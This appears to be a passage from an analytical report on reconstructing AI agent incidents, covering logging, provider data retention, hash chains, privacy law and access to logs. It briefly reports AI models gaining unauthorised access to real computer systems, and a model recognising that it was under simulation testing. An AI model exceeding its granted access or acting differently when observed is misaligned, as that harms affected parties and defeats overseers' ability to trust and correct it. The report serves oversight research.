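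Those frequencies are good evidence that an explicit prohibition had a large effect, whereas information about the target did not. They do not show how the original run would have gone with the prohibition added and the same randomness, but the differences are so large that this limitation would matter to few people.

To show which step caused the outcome, Järviniemi and colleagues needed the full transcript, the model and a convincing simulation. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it too often recognised that it was in a simulation. They write that the chain of thought was crucial to understanding the incident, although they could not verify it. Mahale's list does not name the chain of thought, though a provider might count it as an output.

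The same approach would probably be enough for the applicant whose second bank statement failed to load. Suppose an investigator reran the assessment 100 times with the error message and 100 times with the statement, and the score fell below the cut-off in 97 of the runs with the error and 4 of the runs with the statement. The investigator could conclude that the failed tool caused the refusal without needing the original random numbers. If the counts were 60 and 50, the investigator could say only that the error made a refusal somewhat more likely. Fixing the randomness might then help show whether the error changed this applicant's result.

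Even that answer would depend on the method used to hold the randomness fixed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that one common method always makes the originally chosen token more likely than it would be in a fresh run. A company could therefore pick a method that tends to show that its error changed nothing.

For most incidents, the useful parts of the specification are level 1, the versions and the tool state, as long as somebody also keeps the model available. The random key is worth adding where a company controls its own model. Storing the probabilities is hard to justify until someone shows on a real agent that they change an investigator's conclusion.

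### One decision, several agents

Unlike the four-step chain, a decision may not follow a single sequence of steps. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* calls this "decision diffusion". A coordinating agent splits a task among other agents, which may delegate further, and then combines the results. For example, a loan refusal might come from one agent that verified income, another that looked for fraud and a third that weighed their reports. The decision is then a branching graph of smaller decisions, each with its own inputs and often its own log.

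The paper proposes that every agent record the task it received, the constraints it checked, the tasks it passed on and its output, with identifiers that link each task to the one it came from. The proposal does not require logging the chain of thought, but it does call for checks by ordinary software to support an agent's stated reasons. It has not been implemented. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, similarly conclude that existing audit logs record individual actions well, but that reconstructing who delegated what authority requires each event to have a lasting identifier for the delegation behind it.

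Identifiers would let an investigator assemble the graph but not test it. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method, C3, that fixes the history up to one agent's message, tries alternative messages and compares what follows. The other agents must respond to each alternative. If the fraud check runs on a supplier's servers, the lender cannot make the supplier disclose its agent's prompts or rerun the agent with the same random numbers. The lender could still send altered requests and observe the replies, if the supplier had not changed the agent since the refusal.

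## What companies keep in practice, and who can see it

The main model companies normally delete prompts and responses after about 30 days, and some business customers have "zero data retention" contracts under which the company stores none. A lender that investigates a loan refusal six weeks later may therefore find that its agent's model provider no longer has the prompts and responses.

### Thirty days, or nothing

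The table gives the standard terms for companies that build on these models, from the current documentation of OpenAI and Google Cloud and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Company | What it keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts and responses, in logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Inputs and outputs that its software flags as breaking its usage policy | Up to 2 years |
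| Google Cloud | Prompts that its software flags as suspicious | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud | All prompts and responses for Anthropic's most capable models | Up to 30 days |

The companies chose these periods mainly to catch customers who misuse the models. Anthropic might keep a request for malware for two years. But if an agent miscounted an applicant's income, Anthropic would probably delete the record after 30 days, because the conversation breaks no usage policy. The AI Act's six-month minimum would not usually prevent this, since it does not bind a company that only supplies the model.

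OpenAI keeps the saved state of agents built with its agents service until the customer deletes it, but files that an agent writes in an OpenAI-hosted code container disappear when the container expires. OpenAI also gives enterprise customers compliance logs that last 30 days, and customers must download them continuously to keep them longer.

Zero data retention became disputed in 2026. In June, Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. The company expected customers to dislike the change and feared losing business, according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires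 data logs* (2026).

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the content stays on servers the customer controls and software searches it for signs of misuse. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system after complaints from customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. In the system that Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes, a bank can store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and the alerts go to the bank's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use zero retention for their internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

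For an investigator, both systems are better than ordinary zero retention because the content still exists somewhere. But they are designed for detection, which needs only recent data, and the customer who holds the record may be the one at fault.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must first notify the customer in writing. OpenAI could then keep a record of a second incident, but the content of the first would already be gone, and the notice might lead a malicious customer to go elsewhere.

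### What monitoring software leaves out by default

A company that builds an agent can log its prompts before sending them to the model. Whether it does depends partly on the default settings of its monitoring software. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for such software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against recording instructions, inputs, outputs, the arguments and results of tool calls, or the documents an agent retrieves, unless the software's user opts in. The stated reasons are that this content is often large and sensitive, that storing it can be expensive or restricted by regulation, and that the people who maintain a system should not necessarily see its users' data.

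Under these defaults, the credit-scoring agent that could not open an applicant's second bank statement would leave a log entry for the tool call, probably with the tool's name and an identifier. If the tool reported a failure, the entry would also need an error type, such as a timeout. An investigator would then learn that a tool had failed, which the three-line log did not show. But if the tool returned an ordinary reply with the words "could not read file", the software might record a success. Either way, the investigator could not see which file had failed or that the model had gone on to count only half of the applicant's income.

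OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with large or sensitive data store the content separately and put a reference to it in the log. This would suit investigations well, because a company could restrict access to the content without losing the sequence of events. However, OpenTelemetry's conventions are still in development and contain only a to-do note where they should explain how to record the references.

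It is hard to tell how many companies change the defaults. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents. Twelve either gave users no way to monitor their usage or only notified them when they reached a limit, according to quotations in beSpacific's *MIT*. For many enterprise agents, the public information did not make clear whether anyone could monitor individual runs. The researchers did not test the agents, and developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries, according to the index's *Further Details*. The index is therefore weak evidence of what companies log internally, though it is good evidence of what a prospective customer can find out.

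*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It concludes that few documented deployments can reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let someone contest it afterwards.

### Nobody holds the whole record

Even a company that logs everything it receives will not usually have the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI has withheld it from customers since releasing its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. One reason it gave was competitive advantage, since rivals could use the text to train their own models. Another was safety, since OpenAI wanted to monitor reasoning it had not trained to look acceptable and did not want to show such text to users.

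The safety argument has some merit, because a provider that had to publish all of its models' reasoning might train them to write cleaner text that was worse evidence. But this concern applies to showing the text to every user, not to keeping it for investigators.

The model company does not see what happens inside the agent's tools. OpenAI warns that data sent to outside tool servers falls under those servers' retention policies, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about data that third parties handle during web searches.

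For the bank's credit-scoring agent, the records might be divided like this:

| Record | Who could have it |
|---|---|
| The loan officer's decision | The bank |
| Tool calls and their results | The software firm that built the agent |
| The assembled prompt | The software firm, if it logs prompts; the model company, usually for up to 30 days |
| The raw chain of thought | The model company, if it stores it |
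| How the credit bureau produced its report | The bureau |

The AI Act's duty covers only logs under a company's own control, so the software firm and the bank could both comply fully even if the prompt and the reasoning were lost. Contracts also partly determine what a company controls. If the firm signs a zero-retention agreement with the model company and does not log the prompts itself, no one has a log of them, and the firm may not have broken any duty.

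Encryption can split access to a single record between two companies. Under zero retention, OpenAI can send the customer an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer returns with its next request. OpenAI decrypts it temporarily and keeps no text afterward. The customer cannot read its copy without OpenAI's key. After an incident, the two companies could in principle recover the reasoning together if the customer had saved the encrypted copy and OpenAI still had the key. The AI Act does not require either of them to prepare for this.

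If a customer such as a bank stores its agent's recent prompts and outputs in its own cloud, a regulator could argue that these are now logs under the bank's control, which it must keep for six months. The bank could reply that the duty covers the logs that Article 12 requires, not copies it holds for Anthropic's safety monitoring. The Act does not clearly settle this.

### Privacy and the New York Times order

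People give agents medical letters, contracts and passwords, so a complete archive of prompts would be valuable to thieves and could let employers monitor their staff. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires.

Article 12 of the AI Act is vague about what to log, so a company that stores every prompt has to explain why a less detailed log would not be enough. A precise rule would make keeping prompts easier to justify, because the company could point to a legal obligation. The maximum fine is also higher for breaking the GDPR's storage limits (4% of worldwide turnover) than for breaking the AI Act's logging duties (3%), so a cautious lawyer would probably advise keeping less.

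The best-known conflict between privacy and preservation arose from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted and most data from companies building on OpenAI's models. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-data-retention agreements.

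The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete the conversation, so ordinary deletion would destroy relevant evidence. OpenAI called this speculation. It said the order could conflict with privacy laws elsewhere and forced it to break its promises to hundreds of millions of users who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June 2025.

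The general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers identified.

The parties then disputed access to the logs, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant and proposed to search for relevant ones instead. But the publishers needed the other conversations too, because calculating how often a model copies articles requires a sample that includes conversations where it doesn't. Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

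OpenAI had a reasonable complaint that the first order was too broad, since it required the company to keep data from a huge number of people for more than four months. The later sample seems a better compromise, but it was possible only because OpenAI still had a large store of conversations to draw from. A similar order could not have recovered anything from a customer with zero retention.

### Ways to keep less, and what they cost

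*Redaction* removes names, account numbers and other sensitive details. If the software always replaces a given name with the same code, investigators can still follow one person through a log. But sensitive text is often the evidence they need, such as the words of the malicious email in EchoLeak or the applicant's income in the loan refusal.

Under *staged retention*, a company keeps everything for a short time and a reduced record for longer. It might keep full prompts for 90 days, then delete the text but keep the versions, tool names and identifiers for two years. If an applicant complained on day 100, investigators would have only the reduced record. This works best for failures that people notice quickly, such as a deleted database, and worst for those that take longer to notice, such as discrimination.

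A *legal hold* suspends deletion once someone expects an investigation or a lawsuit. It affects far fewer people than general retention, but it works only if the company learns of the incident in time and can find the right records. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI's users can attach a conversation identifier to a complaint, which lets the company locate the log. A person harmed by someone else's agent would not have that identifier.

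*Sealed access* means storing the content in encrypted form and opening it only under agreed conditions. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read retained conversations, and says it records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. How much sealed access hinders an investigation depends on who holds the key. A customer that holds its own key can refuse to use it, and if the key is destroyed, nobody can read the record. Giving the key to an independent organisation would avoid this, but companies would then have to trust that organisation with their secrets.

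Redaction and staged retention both permanently discard information, so a company has to guess in advance what an investigator will need. Sealed access avoids this guess, so it seems the better choice for agents that can do serious harm.

### What a hash chain can prove

A bank may hold the only record of its own mistake, so outsiders need a way to tell whether it has changed the record. The usual tool is a hash chain. A hash function computes a short fingerprint from each entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing one entry changes every fingerprint that follows.

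In a simplified version with small numbers, the software converts each log entry into a number. It then calculates the entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 10, adding the entry's number, and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. For the first entry, it uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after altering the second entry |
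|---|---|---|---|
| First bank statement read | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second bank statement failed | 35 | 58 | 43 |
| Score: 512 | 51 | 49 | 93 |

For example, the second fingerprint is the remainder of 155 (12 × 10 + 35), which is 58. Suppose the bank later changes the second entry to "Second bank statement read", with the number 20. The last fingerprint is now 93 instead of 49, although the last entry hasn't changed. If the bank had sent the 49 to its regulator on the day of the assessment, the regulator would know that something had changed. Real systems use fingerprints so long that nobody can in practice find a different text with the same fingerprint.

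If the 49 never left the bank, the bank could recalculate the whole chain and present 93 as the original. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) acknowledges this limit in PunkGo, a system that records what agents do on a person's own computer. PunkGo protects the log from the agent, but not from someone with full control of the machine.

PunkGo combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains, forming a tree, so a checker does not have to recalculate the whole log. In a log of 10,000 entries, proving that an entry belongs takes 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes.

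Neither a chain nor a tree can prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the scaffolding had wrongly recorded the second statement as read, the fingerprints would still have matched, as they did for the false records in Dai and colleagues' experiment. The fingerprints would also match if the software had never logged the second statement. If someone deletes the last entry, the remaining chain is still valid and ends in 58, so an outsider can detect the deletion only with a later fingerprint.

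*Agentic process evidence* proposes blocking the release of any software change that lacks a signed record of the agent sessions behind it. This would give developers a strong reason not to lose records, but it is only a partial remedy because a valid record could still omit a session that the recording software failed to capture. The proposal comes from employees of JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing code, and they have not yet reported using the design.

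Hash chains can also conflict with deletion, because removing an entry's text makes its fingerprint impossible to check. A company can avoid this by storing the content elsewhere and putting only its fingerprint in the chain. It can then delete the content when the retention period ends without invalidating the chain. However, someone could still recover a short deleted entry, such as a salary, by trying every likely figure until the fingerprint matched. To prevent this, the software needs to add a random secret to the content before computing the fingerprint, and delete the secret along with the content.

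### When companies decide whether a rule applies

Logging rules matter only if a company accepts that it has a duty to log. Under the AI Act, a provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for an exemption from the high-risk rules. New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, gives some idea of how companies use such discretion.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly to mean that the tool's output must be the only factor, carry more weight than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion that a person reached in another way. An employer can therefore decide that its tool is outside the law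 because recruiters also consider other factors.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider cannot tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because some did not use such tools and others may have decided that their tools were exempt. The researchers called this "null compliance".

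The New York State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, suggests that legitimate exemptions don't fully explain the low numbers. The city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied heavily on complaints but had received only two. Candidates rarely know that software has ranked them, so few would know to complain.

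This evidence applies only partly to logging under the AI Act. Publishing a bias audit can attract lawsuits, whereas a log normally stays inside the company, so companies have less reason to avoid logging. The Act's fines are also far larger than New York's, which start at no more than $500. But a missing log is harder to notice than a missing web page, and the Act's categories leave room for disagreement about which systems are high-risk. In 2023, the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 business uses of AI under the draft Act. It considered 18% high-risk and 42% not high-risk, and could not clearly place the other 40%. Legislators have since changed the text, so the proportions may be different now.

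### Who can obtain an agent's logs

A company that uses an agent can see its own records and any others its contracts entitle it to see. A person whose data an agent processed can ask for a copy of it under the GDPR, but has to know which company to ask and will get nothing if the company has deleted the data. The AI Act will give authorities the right to see the logs of high-risk systems, but not until December 2027 at the earliest. The EU's AI Office can already request information from the developers of general-purpose models.

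Courts can order much broader disclosure, but the process is slow. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and a district judge did not uphold its right to the sample until January 2026. Under standard terms, a model company would have deleted the ordinary logs of a 2023 agent incident about two years before that ruling.

Outside researchers have no general right to see agent logs. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but the AI Act has no equivalent. Wijk and colleagues could read OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI invited them. Anthropic said in September that it was planning an independent review with METR after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

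Other researchers work with runs they produce themselves, material that agents leave in public, or logs that users donate. WildChat, for example, contains a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access. Most are ordinary chats, and people who know that researchers will read their conversations may ask for different things than they otherwise would.

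Storing logs with customers could make research on real use even harder. A model company that keeps prompts and outputs centrally can count how often its model makes a certain mistake across thousands of customers. If each bank and hospital keeps its own logs, a researcher will need permission from every one of them to get the same figure, and the customers with the worst failures have the least reason to agree.
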